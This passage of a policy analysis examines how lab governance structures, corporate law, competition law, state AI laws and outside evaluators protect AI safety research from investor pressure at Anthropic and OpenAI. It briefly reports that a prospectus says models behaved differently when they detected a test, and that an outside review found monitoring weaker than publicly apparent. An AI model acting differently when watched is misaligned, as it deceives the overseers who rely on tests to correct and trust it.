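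There is no public case of the Trust's trustees stopping something that an investor wanted. One of the Trust's directors resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not chosen a replacement by 7 October. For more than four months, they had picked only three of the six serving directors, and Amodei could break a tie. The Trust was also in place when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training, although the trustees may have agreed with that decision. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the stock-market listing to put more pressure on the structure.

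### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business but can appoint and remove all its directors. OpenAI confirmed this power in an agreement with California's attorney general, who oversees the state's charities, when it restructured in October 2025. Microsoft's larger stake therefore doesn't let it choose OpenAI's board.

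The agreement also covers the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation. The committee can require changes to OpenAI's safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power over a single release. If Microsoft pressed for an early launch to increase its share of revenue, the committee could block it without first replacing any directors.

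Delaware's attorney general obtained similar commitments before allowing OpenAI's restructuring. On questions of safety and security, directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must also give the attorney general advance notice of major changes to its governance. The attorney general can step in if OpenAI breaks these commitments. Anthropic isn't subject to this kind of oversight because no charity controls it.

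Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they are supposed to oversee, which weakens the protection. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Aprill still thinks the settlement is stronger than an earlier plan that would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends meetings of the commercial board as an observer without a vote.

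Ordinarily, an internal group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can stop a release only if it learns of a problem in time and is willing to overrule him. The directors who removed Altman in 2023 also had clear legal authority, but they reinstated him within days because the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft.

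The committee's powers cover procedures and releases, so they would not stop OpenAI from breaking up another team like Superalignment. The committee might learn of such a decision but wouldn't have to announce it. Aprill noted that outsiders can't easily judge how well OpenAI is governed because the company has to publish so little.

### What public benefit status requires

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Each company's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and the public purpose in its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

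This duty mainly helps directors who want to refuse an investor. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, cites a Delaware ruling from July 2026, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. The court held that directors of an ordinary corporation must focus solely on shareholders' wealth, while those of a public benefit corporation must balance it with other interests. Gadinis, who teaches law at Berkeley, told Ortutay that Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter in 2022 that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered that concern.

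The duty doesn't require any particular amount of safety research. Under Delaware's statute, directors generally satisfy it if they are well informed, have no conflict of interest and make a decision that some person of sound judgement could approve. A board could probably halve its safety research and pass that test by citing competition.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance investors' financial interests against other interests. At a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. A safety researcher who loses a job, or a member of the public who fears a dangerous model, can't sue without owning that many. Amazon could easily meet the threshold, and it might argue that the directors had given its financial interests too little weight.

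Delaware law also requires the company to report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has pursued its public benefit. The report could include the number of safety researchers and their share of computing power, but the company can largely choose what to measure. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in this. Other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are far smaller, so they are not a good precedent for how directors will behave when hundreds of billions of dollars are at stake.

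### Competition law

US competition law limits some of the ways a company can gain influence over a competitor. Section 8 of the Clayton Act bans anyone from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies, unless their competing sales are small. Regulators and private parties can both enforce the ban. If Amazon and Anthropic count as competitors, it would keep an Amazon executive off Anthropic's board, which would deny Amazon a vote and a source of information. Courts have not settled whether the ban covers board observers.

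The ban is also difficult to apply when a partner gradually becomes a competitor. For example, whether Reid Hoffman could lawfully sit on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI depended partly on when the two companies began to compete.

Companies must usually notify regulators before buying a large block of voting shares. A buyer is exempt if it will own no more than 10%, is buying solely as an investment and doesn't intend to influence basic business decisions. A cloud company with a right to consult a lab's managers would struggle to meet that test. But the notice requirement doesn't apply to shares that carry no vote for directors, so an investor can build up a stake like Amazon's 14.6% in non-voting shares without this kind of review. Cunningham and colleagues found that takeovers of competing drug projects clustered just below the reporting threshold, so escaping review may matter.

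A deal that doesn't require notice to regulators can still be illegal. The Clayton Act prohibits any purchase of shares that may substantially reduce competition, and regulators can challenge a purchase years later. They could ask a court to make the investor sell its stake or give up its rights to consult the lab's managers. They could also seek an information barrier between the investor's employees who deal with the lab and those who develop its own models. Such a barrier might make the lab's researchers more willing to share awkward results.

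Cutting safety research often doesn't reduce competition. Suppose a cloud company persuades a lab to move twenty people from research on concealed aims to making its model better at spreadsheets. Customers get a better product and the lab becomes a stronger competitor, so a competition regulator has no reason to object. Competition law can even discourage caution. Two labs that agree to delay their models for further testing could face a claim that they are illegally restricting supply, and Amodei has said that part of his plan for a coordinated slowdown would need government support to be legal.

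Regulators' power to demand documents may be more useful here than their power to block deals. The FTC's report on cloud partnerships revealed exclusivity, information-sharing and consultation rights that the companies had mostly kept confidential. A similar inquiry could examine how investors' requests affected research budgets, at least where the research is relevant to competition. Scrutiny can also change companies' behaviour without a ruling, and it may have helped persuade Microsoft to give up its observer seat at OpenAI.

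### State AI laws and whistleblowers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models, and these laws apply regardless of who owns a lab. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires a framework, and requires incident reports within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law also requires annual independent audits from 2028.

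These laws make it harder for an investor to get a lab to quietly drop a safety test it promised. Under SB 53, a lab can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, and it must publish and explain any material change to that framework. Under such a rule, Anthropic could still have removed its commitment to pause training, but it would have had to disclose the change.

State officials enforce the penalties, which are small for companies of this size. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much revenue in less than eight minutes on average. A public finding that Anthropic had broken its safety promises would probably hurt it more than a fine, particularly with the large corporate customers who provide most of its revenue.

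The frameworks cover how labs manage the risks of their models, and none of these laws requires a lab to report how it divides staff or computing power among research questions. A lab could close its interpretability team and still comply fully if its framework didn't depend on that team's work. Illinois's auditors may see more than the public does, but an audit of compliance with a framework won't necessarily include research that isn't in the framework.

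SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the law. An employee who revealed that an investor had got a dangerous model released early would have a good claim to protection. The law probably wouldn't protect one who revealed that an investor had persuaded managers to fund product research instead of interpretability, because a change of priorities is legal and seldom creates an immediate danger.

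Employees can still be the best source of evidence about an investor's influence, as a former OpenAI employee was for Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India. Whistleblower protection that covered reports of investor interference in safety research would help expose informal pressure, which shareholder votes don't record. It would help less when a lab changes its research in anticipation of what an investor wants, because employees would have no request to report.

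### Evaluators inside the labs

An outside evaluator working inside a lab could notice a change in research well before it affected the lab's publications. The evaluators now at Anthropic, for example, might hear that a team had lost its chips or that managers had delayed a paper.

Gadinis considers monitoring the weakest part of Anthropic's safeguards. People who run companies often hide failures, and in scandals from Enron to FTX, insiders knew about them long before outsiders did. Anthropic's prospectus warns that its models have behaved differently when they detect a test, that its monitoring doesn't cover every use of them, and that it may know less about its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. Evaluators hired to investigate these problems will have little time to study the research budget unless someone asks them to.

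Confidential access can help outside reviewers find weaknesses that a company's public reports don't reveal. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July. METR thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

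METR was assessing the danger from existing models, so its review doesn't establish whether Anthropic had moved people away from safety research or why. But the same method would work for that question. A reviewer could compare budgets before and after an investment, read managers' messages explaining a cut, and publish conclusions without revealing trade secrets. Anthropic would have to agree, because no law gives METR a right to those records.

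### What would protect the research itself

The strongest existing protections keep investors from outvoting a lab's leaders, but they do little about an investor that controls computing power or money the lab needs. At Anthropic, the Trust and the founders can't vote away suppliers' contractual rights, though Zinner notes that having these rights doesn't mean any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

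Cash gives Anthropic some protection against pressure from investors. It expects to keep about $117 billion from selling shares in November, and $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the twelve months from the end of September. It could therefore meet those commitments without another investment from a cloud company. Google and the chipmaker AMD had also promised to invest $12.5 billion on certain conditions, but they bought the shares early, so neither can withhold that money if Anthropic misses a target. ImmuLogic protected itself similarly in 1991 by selling shares to the public before it negotiated an alliance. But Anthropic's new shareholders will also have financial expectations, and having cash doesn't guarantee that the company can get chips during a shortage.

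Buying computing from several suppliers would reduce the damage that any one of them could do. If a lab buys 90 units from one company and that company withholds a third, the lab loses 30 units. If it buys 30 units from each of three companies and one withholds a third, it loses 10. But the lab must be able to move its work between different kinds of chips, and each supplier may want its own guaranteed minimum payment. Using several suppliers also doesn't help when they all want the same thing. For example, three cloud companies that each lose sales when a lab pauses would all prefer it not to pause.

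A reserved safety budget deals more directly with shortages. In the earlier example, a lab expected 100 units of computing, received 90, and used all of them for training and customers. A rule that reserved 10% of whatever arrived would have given safety experiments 9 units and left 81, instead of 90, for training and customers.

OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team shows how a rule reserving computing for safety research can fail, because it set no yearly minimum and gave nobody outside management a way to enforce it. A better rule would set an amount for each quarter and require the trustees or a safety committee to approve any cut. It would also need to define safety research narrowly, or managers could meet the target by relabelling work on making models more helpful. Researchers should be able to carry over unused computing, since they might otherwise run experiments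 just to use it up.

The reserve would protect the amount of safety research better than its direction. An investor could still encourage a lab to study the faults that annoy customers, and the lab would meet its quota while doing less research on concealed aims in AI models.

A published record of investor contacts could help outsiders notice when an investor influences a lab's research. It would list when the investor's executives discussed safety research, testing or release dates with the lab's leaders, what they asked for and what the lab did. It would have to exempt routine talks between engineers, because companies that design chips together may hold hundreds of meetings a year. To protect its plans, the lab could give the record to the trustees or the safety committee immediately and publish it after six months.

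A record of a lab's contacts with its investors would probably have included Microsoft's revenue target for OpenAI if it had covered the terms of future investments. It would have missed Jassy's call to the treasury secretary, because Anthropic took no part in it. Executives might also move sensitive conversations to private calls once they knew about the record, and a lab that guessed what its investor wanted would have nothing to record. Outsiders would learn most from the record if the lab also published its yearly staff and computing figures. If a third of a lab's interpretability researchers moved to product work soon after an investor had complained about slow releases, a trustee or an auditor would know which decision to ask about.
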